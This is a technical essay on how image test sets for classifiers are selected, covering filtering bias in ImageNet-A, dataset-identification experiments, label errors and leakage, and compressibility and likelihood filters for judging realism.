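ObjectNet's creators wanted to test particular changes, not images that were "difficult for arbitrary reasons", as they put it in a passage quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues accepted any reason for difficulty, provided the photograph was unaltered and clear to people. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image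 and deleted the image if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

For dragonflies, this left 8,925 of 81,413 images. A limit of 15 images for each type of confusion, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx, reduced these to 1,452. Graduate students then picked 80 by hand, about one in a thousand of the original images. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students would label about 90% of them correctly.

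A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, while ordinary models get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. Training methods that had greatly improved accuracy on artificially altered photographs made little difference. ResNet-152, a larger network in the same family, scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, which has quite a different design, scored 28.2%.

It is tempting to read these numbers as a ranking, but they don't measure accuracy in the usual sense. If $f_0$ is the model used for filtering and $g$ the model under test, the score estimates

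$$\Pr\big[g(x)=y \;\big|\; f_0(x)\neq y\big],$$

which depends on how good $g$ is and on how closely its mistakes resemble those of $f_0$. Suppose three models each get 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and a tester keeps the 100 that the first model missed. If the second model shares 80 of those mistakes and the third shares 10, they score 20% and 90% on the filtered set. The first scores zero. All three are equally accurate on the full collection, and if the tester had filtered with the third model, it would have come last.

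Some of DeiT-base's lead over ResNet-152 could therefore come from being less like ResNet-50, and the scores alone don't show how much. The filtered set is still good evidence that the models share weaknesses. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would all have scored about as well as they do on normal photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also looked through the images and found recognisable failure modes, such as models that associate shovels with snow or hummingbirds with feeders. But a tester can't use the set to estimate how common these failures are, because the filter removed the successes and the limit of 15 removed most of the frequent confusions. A tester who keeps a random sample of the deleted images can at least estimate the overall accuracy.

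The models tested on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A in these studies date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. The effects of the selection rules are more likely to last, because they come from how each set was built.

### Telling which dataset a photograph came from

A more direct way to check whether two collections sample the same distribution is to train a model to tell them apart. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared popular image datasets and included a game, "Name That Dataset", in which the task was to identify which of twelve datasets, including ImageNet, PASCAL and Caltech 101, a picture came from. According to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024), classifiers could do this with high accuracy, and models trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

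Researchers spent the following decade building larger and more varied collections, so Liu and He repeated the game with six of them. In the main experiment, they trained a network on a million images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (images with captions from the wider web) and DataComp (images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). The network then identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

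If the three datasets had sampled the same distribution, no classifier could have beaten guessing on new images. Liu and He confirmed this with three random samples from YFCC alone, on which the network scored about 33%. The accuracy also puts a lower limit on how different the datasets are. Let $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, the total variation distance, be the largest difference between the shares that any one group of images has in $P$ and in $Q$. For three datasets with densities $p_1,p_2,p_3$, a classifier with accuracy $a$ satisfies

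$$3a \;\le\; \int \max(p_1,p_2,p_3) \;\le\; 1+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_3).$$

The same holds whichever dataset comes first. Averaging the three versions gives a mean distance between pairs of at least $(3a-1)/2$. For $a=0.847$ this is 0.77, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

To test whether the difference was something trivial, such as the compression settings each website uses, Liu and He damaged all the images before training and testing. Accuracy was still 78.1% with heavy blur and 68.4% when they shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, so fine traces of compression can't be the main explanation.

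The source of the images seems to matter a good deal. Of the twenty possible combinations of three datasets from the six, only four gave an accuracy below 80%. Those four are the only combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl.

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, which fits what users upload to Flickr. Web collections contain more advertisements and infographics. DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image, possibly because its makers favoured images that resembled ImageNet's. If so, this filtering carried ImageNet's bias towards single objects into a much larger collection.

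A collection of a hundred million photographs can still come from a narrow source. *YFCC100M* (2015) explains that its images were all uploaded to Flickr from 2004 to 2014 under a licence that permits reuse, and *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) notes a skew towards the United States and towards users who upload a lot.

None of this makes one collection more natural than another, and a difference that a classifier can detect need not affect the task. If someone put a green frame around every picture in a test set, a classifier would recognise the set perfectly, but the objects would be no harder to name. Liu and He tested whether the differences between datasets have practical consequences. They trained networks without labels on each dataset and measured their loss, a score where lower is better, on every dataset. On each one, the network trained on that dataset did best, while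 training on an equal mixture of all six gave the best average loss. This suggests that the differences matter for learning, although this kind of loss does not directly measure mistakes on a labelling task.

Testers therefore can't credibly claim that any of these collections samples "the" natural distribution, but they can defend a narrower claim, such as "Flickr photographs from these years that most annotators matched to the search term". They have to check separately whether those photographs resemble the deployment distribution, for instance by training a classifier to tell the test images from a sample of images the deployed model has received.

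### Wrong labels and leaked images

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.8%. A label can pass this check and still penalise a correct answer. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query fixed the label before any annotator saw the image, and the annotators only confirmed that the object was present. If a search for "mug" returns a desk with a mug and a keyboard, the label "mug" is correct, but a model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a large share of images contain several classes, and their graduate students memorised the class list to keep such images out of ImageNet-A.

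Label errors matter more as models improve. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right on 99% of images scores about 96%, and three quarters of its apparent mistakes come from wrong labels. A model that scores above 97% must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. It may have learned the annotators' habits or seen the test images during training.

Leakage of this kind has already happened between photographic datasets. Barbu and colleagues mention that a popular collection of bird photographs turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results. If a model is always right on leaked images and they make up a share $\lambda$ of the test set, its measured accuracy is

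$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,a ,$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on the rest. With $a=80\%$, a leak of 5% adds one point, which can be enough to change the order of two close competitors.

Test photographs from public websites are especially likely to appear in training data. ImageNetV2 consists of Flickr photographs from around the period that YFCC covers, so the training data of a model trained on YFCC may include some of them. DataComp contains one billion images with text from across the web, and LAION contains two billion. Interpreting a current model's score on a public test set therefore requires knowing whether the model's developers searched its training data for copies of the test images.

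Barbu and colleagues took precautions to keep models from being trained on ObjectNet's images. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms of use forbid updating any model on its images. Each image also has a red border one pixel wide so that people can search training sets for copies. Testers remove the border just before use. The border helps only if whoever copied the image left it in place. Collectors can keep test images out of training sets more reliably by taking new photographs and not publishing them, but then outsiders can't inspect the labels.

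### What a collector should record

Later researchers can correct for a selection step only if they know what it was. For a set of web photographs, the useful records are:

- the websites, upload dates and licences, and how many images came from each uploader
- the exact queries and languages, the search engine, the date of the search and the position of each image in the results
- every automatic filter, including the model and threshold, with a random sample of the images it removed
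- the question annotators answered, how the collector recruited and paid them, and each individual vote
- any search for copies in common training sets, and how similar two images had to be to count as a match.

Individual votes are worth keeping after they have been added up. Engstrom and colleagues needed them to find the bias in the original ImageNetV2 data. The collector can also divide the annotators into two groups, and use one group's votes to choose images and the other's to report how clear those images are. This prevents votes that were high by chance from affecting both the selection and the reported clarity.

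A collector can also split the finished images at random into two test sets and keep one hidden for several years. Both sets then come from the same distribution, so if a model's accuracy later differs between them by more than chance would explain, that suggests overfitting or leakage. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so they had to rebuild the test sets and then work out whether the models or the photographs had caused the drop in accuracy.

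## Using compressibility to restrict a test set

Websites, search engines and annotators all influence which photographs end up in a collection. A tester could try to avoid their influence by selecting images with a rule that uses only pixel values. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a computer can store the picture in less space, whereas static contains no redundancy to remove. Calude and Lewis (2011), in *Is there a universal image generator?*, propose that all the images people can tell apart are compressible, though not too simple. They wanted to know whether one program could generate every such image and nothing else, but their proposal also suggests filtering a test set by keeping only the images that compress well.

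### Code length and Kolmogorov complexity

A lossless compressor is a program that stores a file in fewer bits and can restore it exactly. Many image compressors predict each value from its neighbours and store only the error of the prediction, which is small in smooth areas. The code length $L(x)$ is the number of bits the compressor needs to store image $x$. Dividing it by the number of colour values gives the bits per dimension. An uncompressed 64 × 64 colour image takes 98,304 bits, or 8 bits per dimension. If $n$ is the uncompressed size and $\tau$ a threshold such as one half, the filter keeps $x$ when

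$$L(x) \le \tau n .$$

Code length depends on the compressor. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, removes most of this dependence. Calude and Lewis illustrate $K(x)$ with strings of digits. A short loop can print a long row of ones, and a slightly longer program can print "123" over and over, but a program for digits without any pattern has to contain all of them. The choice of programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a fixed amount, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length.

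No program can compute $K(x)$ for every image. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all possible images and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the complexity of the image it printed could not exceed a million bits.

A real compressor still provides an upper limit. The compressed file and a decompressor of $d$ bits together form a program that outputs the image, so

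$$K(x) \le L(x) + d .$$

A short code therefore proves that an image is simple, but a long one may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern. Static from a pseudo-random number generator is an extreme example, because ordinary compressors can't shrink it even though its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Calude and Lewis note that a starting number and a short algorithm are enough to reproduce the static exactly. A filter based on Kolmogorov complexity would accept it, so an ordinary compressor is the better choice here.

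### How much of pixel space fails the test

Different images need different codes, and there are only so many short codes. The number of bit strings with at most $n-c$ bits is

$$2^0+2^1+\dots+2^{n-c} = 2^{\,n-c+1}-1 .$$

Every lossless compressor can store fewer than $2^{n-c+1}$ of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit images in $n-c$ bits or fewer, a share below $2^{1-c}$. For a 64 × 64 colour image and a threshold of half the uncompressed size, $n = 98{,}304$ and $c = 49{,}152$. Less than a $2^{-49{,}151}$ share of pixel space therefore passes, or less than one image in $10^{14{,}795}$.

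This removes practically all the static, but it leaves room for more than $10^{14{,}796}$ images, and the bound gives no information about what they look like. That depends on the compressor and the threshold. Calude and Lewis's formal version is very permissive. They suppose that a recognisable image satisfies

$$\log_2 n + \text{constant} \;<\; K(x) \;\le\; n-\log_2 n .$$

For the small colour image, the upper limit requires a saving of only about 17 bits, which static with a row of black pixels in one corner could achieve. Calude and Lewis use these limits to prove that no program can generate all the recognisable images and nothing else. Their proof concerns images of all sizes together. For any single size, the number of images is finite, so a complete list of the recognisable ones could in principle exist, though it would be hopelessly long.

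A threshold of one half, or 4 bits per dimension, can be too strict. According to Calude and Lewis, lossless compressors commonly shrink natural images to about 1/2.5 of their size, or 3.2 bits per dimension, which would pass. But small pictures tend to compress less well, because neighbouring pixels are further apart in the scene. An ideal compressor based on the learned model of Guth and colleagues would use an average of 4.20 bits per pixel for small greyscale ImageNet photographs, so the threshold would exclude a typical one. Colour photographs may compress better because their three channels usually resemble each other, but testers need to measure the code lengths of their own photographs before choosing $\tau$.

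### Patterns that pass

An image of a single colour needs 24 bits for the colour and a short instruction to repeat it. For vertical stripes, a compressor can store one row of 64 pixels and an instruction to repeat it. The row takes 1,536 bits, a 64th of the image's uncompressed size. Both images pass easily even though they show no objects.

A tester could add a lower limit to exclude them, but this has its own problems. Mahon and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Minimum description length clustering to measure meaningful image complexity*, compared several measures of complexity on seven kinds of image, all resized to 224 × 224 pixels. One measure uses the size of the JPEG file relative to the original. JPEG compression permanently discards some detail, so the file size is only a rough substitute for code length. The scores below are averages, and because Mahon and Lukasiewicz rescaled each measure,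 they can only be compared within a column.

| Images | Score based on JPEG size | Mahon and Lukasiewicz's own score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR photographs, enlarged from 32 × 32 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Fine, repeating textures | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits from MNIST | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal stripes | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Half black, half white | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Static | 0.57 | 0.00 |

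With JPEG, diagonal stripes score as high as static, because JPEG stores small blocks of the image as sums of smooth waves and handles sharp edges poorly. A compressor that uses repetition could store the stripes in much less space, so whether they pass depends on the compressor. A lower limit that drops the half-black pictures would also drop the handwritten digits, because both score 0.06.

Some regular patterns can also make a classifier very confident. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, trained on MNIST, would classify with high confidence. As in selective breeding, a computer altered images at random and, for each class, kept the image with the highest confidence so far.

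Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two ways of describing an image. In one, every pixel value could change independently, and the results looked like static. In the other, a small pattern-generating network calculated each pixel's colour from its position. These networks combine functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so their images tend to be symmetrical and repetitive. They describe such images as containing "compressible patterns".

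For the ImageNet network, the regular images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as natural images. The static-like images reached only 21.59%, even after four times as many rounds, but the search still found static-like images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The MNIST network was easier to fool, and both kinds of image reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 rounds.

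People would not have recognised most of these images without knowing the label, although many contained a hint of the object. The "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on a white background.

A compressibility filter would reject the static-like images but probably keep the regular ones, which produced high confidence for most ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues do not report file sizes, but the regular images can have very short descriptions. By a rough calculation, a pattern-generating network with 100 connections, stored at 64 bits each, takes 6,400 bits plus a fixed program to run it, while an uncompressed 256 × 256 colour image takes 1,572,864 bits. An ordinary compressor would not recover the network that generated the image, but it usually compresses smooth, repeated shapes well.

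The fooling images show no recognisable object, so they are not valid inputs for a test in which every image must belong to one of the classes. They do matter for a classifier that can answer "none of these", such as the road-sign classifier on a public website, because giving a meaningless pattern a confident label is then a mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that some images evolved to fool one network fooled others too. When they trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starting points, about 64% of the images evolved for one copy got the same label from the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, the figure was 17–21%.

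Training on the fooling images helped in one case. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of them to ImageNet as an extra class, and the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. People had bred these pictures on a website using the same kind of pattern-generating network, so the classifier had partly learned to detect how an image was made. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference.

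These confidence figures are out of date. AlexNet misclassified 42.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and current models are far more accurate. But regular patterns are just as compressible as before, so the filter would still admit them regardless of how current models classify them.

### Photographs that fail

Noise makes a photograph hard to compress even when the scene is simple. Suppose a camera sensor adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ brightness steps to each colour value, independently of the others. Even a compressor that knew the scene perfectly would have to store the noise, which takes on average about

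$$\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2) \;\approx\; 2.05+\log_2\sigma$$

bits per value. At $\sigma = 4$ this comes to 4.05 bits, just over the limit of 4. A photograph of a blank wall could pass by day and fail at night, even though 4 of 256 steps is fairly mild noise. Each doubling of the noise adds another bit.

Real cameras often smooth the noise, which reduces the number of bits needed to store the image. Film grain has a similar effect to sensor noise, but in a colour scan of a black-and-white film the three channels contain nearly the same grain, so a good compressor can store it once per pixel. Saving a noisy photograph as a JPEG also removes some of the noise. The filter might then accept the JPEG and reject the original, although both show the same scene and should have the same label.

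Dense foliage is hard to compress for a different reason. If a leaf is only a pixel or two wide, its colour is hard to predict from the pixels around it. In Mahon and Lukasiewicz's comparison, textures needed more space than ordinary photographs (0.29 versus 0.22). This is consistent with foliage being hard to compress, although the images were repeating textures rather than photographs of forests. A car's camera will record many trees and night scenes, so a test set that excludes them can hide errors that matter in use.

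Mahon and Lukasiewicz designed a score to separate structure from noise. Their program sorts an image's pixels into groups by colour and picks the number of groups that gives the shortest total description of the groups and the leftover differences. It then measures how varied the mixtures of groups are across small patches, and repeats the process at three larger scales. For an image of static, extra groups do not shorten the description, so the program finds a single group and the score is zero.

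This score puts the seven kinds of image in a much more sensible order, and it barely changes when a photograph contains up to 10% added noise, so it would be a better filter than code length for night photographs. But it takes 2 to 8 seconds per image, while most other measures take less than a tenth of a second.

A high score also does not mean that an image is natural. Before rescaling, 300 ImageNet photographs had an average score of 41.77, but the two most intricate of nine computer-generated fractals scored 44.94 and 47.75. A tester who kept every image scoring above the ImageNet average would include both fractals in the test set.

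### Adversarial examples under the same rule

An adversarial change adds detail to a photograph, so one might expect it to lengthen the code enough to fail. A calculation (not a measured result) shows why this is unreliable. Suppose the change $r$ moves every colour value up or down by the same fixed step. Someone who has the original needs only the size of the step and one bit per value for the direction, so

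$$K(x+r) \;\le\; K(x) + 12{,}288 + \text{a small constant}.$$

The increase is at most about one bit per dimension. With a compressor that could use this description, any photograph with a code of up to roughly 36,800 bits would stay below the 49,152-bit limit after the change. If the tester raises the limit to 6 bits per dimension to admit foliage and night scenes, any photograph that starts below about 5 bits per dimension would stay below the new limit after the change.

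An ordinary compressor may need more than one extra bit. If it predicts each value from the one on its left, and the directions in a flat area are random, the prediction is right half the time and two steps too high or too low a quarter of the time each. Storing these errors takes 1.5 bits per value. In a noisy photograph, on the other hand, the change costs very little. With $\sigma = 4$, a change of one brightness step raises the variance from 16 to about 17, which adds

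$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{17}{16}\approx 0.04$$

bits per value, or some 540 bits in total. Differences between ordinary photographs would easily hide that.

Code length also does not depend on whether a change fools the model. A random pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values takes as many bits to encode as one found by searching for a pattern that fools the model, or more if the latter has some regularity. A threshold strict enough to exclude adversarial examples of this kind would therefore also exclude harmless noise of the same size.

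Many other changes take even fewer bits to store. For the door model that always outputs "open" when the top-left pixel is pure red, describing the change takes at most 36 bits, 12 for the position and 24 for the colour. Gilmer and colleagues fooled a hardened digit classifier with straight lines, each of which can be stored as little more than two end points. The filter can thus exclude nearly all of pixel space and still admit most of the altered images close to a photograph.

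### Compressing images before classification

Compression can also serve as a defence. The system compresses every incoming image with a lossy method, decompresses it and classifies the result, rather than rejecting images with long codes. This is meant to discard the adversarial change along with other fine detail. In tests from 2016, JPEG compression often restored much of the lost accuracy when the changes were small, but was not enough against larger ones.

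Those attacks did not account for the compression. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Shin and Song, who bypassed the JPEG defence entirely by designing their changes with it in mind. Räber and colleagues then tested learned compressors, neural networks trained to compress images, against attacks adapted to each one.

Some of these compressors are designed only to reproduce the original closely. Others are also designed to make the restored images resemble natural ones, for instance by replacing discarded leaf textures with plausible ones. Räber and colleagues call this realism and define it by how closely the distribution of restored images matches that of natural images. Two of the compressors, CRDR and MRIC, have adjustable realism, which allows a fairly direct comparison between levels of realism. The classifier was ResNet50, and the attacks could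 change each pixel value by up to 4 of 256 steps.

| Compressor | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the most effective attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 34.5% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 26.7% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 39.0% |

Higher accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of the benefit. With CRDR, the classifier kept 35% of its unaltered accuracy at low realism and 56% at high realism. With MRIC, it kept 51% and 62%.

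Realism makes the attacks harder but does not stop them. When Räber and colleagues ran a longer attack on 5,000 images, accuracy with high-realism CRDR fell from 36.1% to 19.2%. They also added CRDR to eleven classifiers that already had some resistance to attacks, and all eleven became less accurate.

These results concern how the restored image looks, so they don't support treating a short code as a sign that an image is harmless. But if a deployed system compresses its inputs, the test images should go through the same compressor, because compression can change the system's accuracy even on ordinary photographs.

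### Compression as a measure of diversity

Compressors can also help to judge whether a test set contains many near-repeats. If two images have something in common, storing them together should take less space than storing them separately. The normalised compression distance (NCD) uses this idea. Let $a$ be the compressed size of whichever image needs less space, $b$ that of the other, and $j$ the compressed size of the two files joined end to end. The distance is

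$$\mathrm{NCD}=\frac{j-a}{b} .$$

Suppose two images compress to 30,000 and 40,000 bits. If they share nothing, the joined file compresses to about 70,000 bits and the distance is 1. If the compressor can reuse 20,000 bits, the joined file compresses to 50,000 and the distance is 0.5. An ideal compressor would give two identical images a distance close to 0.

Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015), in *Test Set Diameter*, applied a version for whole sets to software testing. For a set $X$, the main quantity is

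$$\mathrm{NCD}_1=\frac{J-a}{B},$$

where $J$ is the compressed size of the whole set, $a$ is that of its most compressible item, and $B$ is the largest compressed size the set can still have after losing one item. The full definition takes the largest value over $X$ and all its subsets. There are far too many subsets to check, so in practice the program removes one item at a time and takes the largest value along the way.

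Feldt and colleagues used this measure to choose varied inputs for conventional programs. At first it mostly picked the longest inputs, since these have the most room to differ. After they restricted the inputs to nearly equal lengths, the chosen sets could be 49–70% smaller than random ones and run almost as much of the code in three Java libraries. In a fourth program with planted faults, the chosen sets needed 45% fewer inputs than random ones to find nearly as many faults. The method was slow, taking 40 to 60 minutes on a 2012 laptop to choose from 1,000 inputs of a couple of hundred bytes each.

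For images, equal file sizes before compression do not solve the problem that Feldt and colleagues had with length. If a set contains $m$ images of pure static, each of which takes $L$ bits, the compressor finds nothing in common between them and

$$\mathrm{NCD}_1 = \frac{mL-L}{(m-1)L}=1 .$$

By this measure, a collection of static is about as diverse as a test set can be.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tested compression distance on image sets. They started with 20 sets of 100 images from a single class and gradually replaced images until each set covered ten classes. They assumed a good measure should rise as classes are added. The average compression distance stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913, with no upward trend.

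Aghababaeyan and colleagues calculated the measure from features, which are numbers that a network trained on ImageNet, here VGG-16, computes to summarise an image. The original pixels of MNIST digits gave similarly poor results. This is probably because the compressor, bzip2, relies on repeated sequences of bytes, and two different pictures of a cat rarely contain the same sequence. When images share almost no sequences, the formula gives a value near 1 however many classes there are. The researchers suspect that the combination of features and compressor is the problem, and leave open whether a better one exists. They dropped the measure because of these results and because each set of 100 images took about an hour.

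Geometric diversity did better. It represents each image as a list of features and measures how widely the lists spread out:

$$G(S)=\det\!\big(VV^{\top}\big),$$

where each row of $V$ contains the features of one image in the set $S$. For two images, this is the squared area of the parallelogram between their feature lists, which is small when the lists point in similar directions. It rose steadily as Aghababaeyan and colleagues added classes. The measure is zero if two images have identical features or if the set has more images than features, so testers have to remove duplicates and extract enough features.

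Aghababaeyan and colleagues then checked whether more diverse sets reveal more faults. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, similar to a failure mode. Retraining a network on most of one group corrected about two thirds of the remaining images in that group but less than a third of the images in other groups, so the groups seem to reflect partly separate problems.

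In four small networks for CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults was 0.25 to 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. More diverse sets tended to reveal more kinds of mistakes, but in preliminary experiments diversity had no significant relation to the error rate. The measure also depends on VGG-16, the network that supplies the features, so two images count as near-duplicates if they differ only in ways that VGG-16 has not learned to distinguish.

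## Using a learned image density to judge realism

A general-purpose compressor applies the same rules to every picture, whether it comes from a car's camera or an office scanner. A generative model, usually built to produce new images, learns from examples how probable other images are. A tester could train one on photographs from a particular source and drop every candidate image that is implausible under the model. This approach seems suitable because realism depends on a stated distribution, and the model is trained on that distribution. However, it is hard to decide from the model's probability whether a single image is realistic.

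### From probability to code length

Some generative models work through an image one value at a time and predict each value from those before it. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the values, the probability of the whole image is

$$P(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

PixelCNN++ works this way. Glow instead converts the image reversibly into a list of numbers with a known distribution and calculates how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

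Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. Guth and colleagues built one that also outputs an image's probability. It learns how the log-probability of a noisy image changes with the pixels and with the amount of noise. With enough noise, every image turns into static with a known distribution, so they can set the overall scale of the probabilities at that noise level and use the learned changes across noise levels to extend it to clean images.

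A probability also determines an ideal file size. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the code lengths satisfy $\sum_x 2^{-L(x)}\le 1$, by much the same counting that limits how many images can have short codes. Short codes are therefore a limited budget, and the average length over images drawn from $P$ is smallest when

$$L(x)=-\log_2 P(x).$$

An image with a probability of one in 1,024 gets a 10-bit code. A coder that uses a wrong model needs more bits on average, so researchers compare models by their average code length on new photographs.

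Guth and colleagues report 3.36 bits per dimension for colour ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. The ideal file then takes $3.36\times 12{,}288\approx 41{,}288$ bits, or 42% of the uncompressed 98,304. This is equivalent to the model giving each correct value a probability of about one in ten, compared with one in 256 for blind guessing. A colour pixel takes about 10.1 bits in total, compared with the 4.20 given earlier for a greyscale pixel.

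Guth and colleagues warn that processing details can change such figures by 0.5 bits per dimension or more, which here means at least 6,144 bits per image. ImageNet exists in two versions at this size, and the smoother one takes about 0.3 bits per dimension less. Many models treat brightness as continuous and output a density, which is a probability per unit of volume. Methods for converting this density to whole brightness steps differ by 0.1 to 0.5 bits per dimension. Some published figures are upper limits, while the 3.36 is an estimate that could be too high or too low. The results Guth and colleagues compare range from 3.81 bits per dimension for Glow to 2.99 for TarFlow, a 2024 model. A cut-off in bits is therefore meaningful only for one model and one way of preparing the images.

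### Keeping the most probable images

The simplest filter keeps an image if the model assigns it a high enough probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that this filter can fail badly, because models sometimes assign higher probabilities to images from another dataset than to those they were trained on.

To find the reason, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and calculated average code lengths for several image collections at 32 × 32 pixels (*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, 2019).

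| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| A single colour | 0.25 |
| Handwritten digits from MNIST | 0.55 |
| Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 1.19 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.21 |
| Photographs of traffic signs | 2.51 |
| Static | 8.22 |

The model uses about one bit less per value to encode house numbers than to encode the CIFAR-10 photographs it was built for. An image has 3,072 values, so the total difference is about 3,100 bits, and a typical house number gets a probability more than $10^{900}$ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A filter that keeps only high-probability images would remove the static but rank blank images above photographs.

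Serrà and colleagues also averaged static over increasingly large blocks until the whole image was one colour. The probability rose steadily as the blocks grew, although none of the images depicted anything. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-probability and compressed file size was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. A probability filter based on those models is therefore nearly a compressibility filter and will make similar mistakes.

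Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the most probable images. They started from partly noised images and removed the noise along a path towards high density, without the fresh randomness that ordinary generation often adds at each step. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images were more probable than any of the 512 ordinary samples they were compared with at various noise levels.

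The most probable images were not realistic. On larger pictures, starting from heavy noise produced blank images, light noise produced blurry pictures, and moderate noise produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their probability, and stronger blur raised it more.

Karczewski and colleagues also report a 97% correlation between the model's density estimates and an image's information content, measured by PNG file size. They used 1,344 images, 192 at each of seven levels of blur. Six in seven images were deliberately blurred, so the correlation mainly reflects how blur affects both quantities. It could be much weaker among sharp photographs.

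*Understanding Likelihood in Diffusion Models*, a summary of this research, suggests several possible explanations. One is that probabilities must add up to 1, and there are far more detailed images than plain ones to share that total. A picture of an apple on a plain background can vary in relatively few ways, while a tree's leaves can be arranged in countless ways.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 99% of a camera's pictures show foliage and 1% show clear sky, and that there are $2^{10{,}000}$ equally likely foliage pictures and $2^{2{,}000}$ equally likely sky pictures. Then

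$$-\log_2 P(\text{one foliage picture})\approx 10{,}000,\qquad -\log_2 P(\text{one sky picture})\approx 2{,}007 .$$

The rarity of sky pictures adds only 7 bits to each one's negative log probability, while the smaller number of possible sky pictures reduces it by 8,000 bits. A filter for high probability would therefore keep the sky pictures, which make up 1% of the images, and drop the rest.

A learned density is a poor guide to how often each kind of image occurs, because small errors per dimension add up. Guth and colleagues estimate that their greyscale model has an error of about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which is tiny compared with the typical difference of 10 decibels per dimension between images. Over 4,096 dimensions, however, that error changes the density by a factor of about $10^{41}$. Testers who want to know what share of a camera's images show foliage should take a random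 sample and count the ones that do.

### Keeping images of average probability

In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) illustrates the problem with using high probability to judge realism with a coin that lands heads slightly more often than tails. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw a thousand heads in a row would suspect a fault. If the chance of heads is 51%, a thousand tosses will nearly always contain between 460 and 560 heads.

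This suggests looking for images whose log-probability is close to the average. If $h$ is the average code length in bits per dimension, the typical set contains the images with

$$\left|-\frac1n\log_2P(x)-h\right|<\delta$$

for some small tolerance $\delta$. For a long sequence of independent draws, the law of large numbers puts nearly every genuine sample in this set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test based on this idea. It detected the foreign images in several of the cases where high probability had failed.

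Typicality excludes the thousand heads from the biased coin if the tolerance is small enough. But Theis points out that it excludes no sequence from a fair coin. Every sequence of $N$ fair tosses has probability $2^{-N}$, so every sequence, including all heads, is typical.

His other example is static in which each pixel value varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve. An image's probability under this distribution depends only on the sum of its squared deviations from mid-grey, which measures overall contrast. For static, this sum is nearly always close to a fixed value. A photograph of a cat can be given the same sum by adjusting its contrast, and the test would then accept the photograph as typical static.

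The test can also accept an unrealistic image. In the experiment by Serrà and colleagues, static was far less probable than photographs at first, but far more probable once it had become a single colour. Someone could therefore choose a block size, or mix several, to make a mosaic of random colours with about the same log-probability as a photograph. A narrow tolerance wouldn't exclude the mosaic, because it can be made to match the average as closely as needed.

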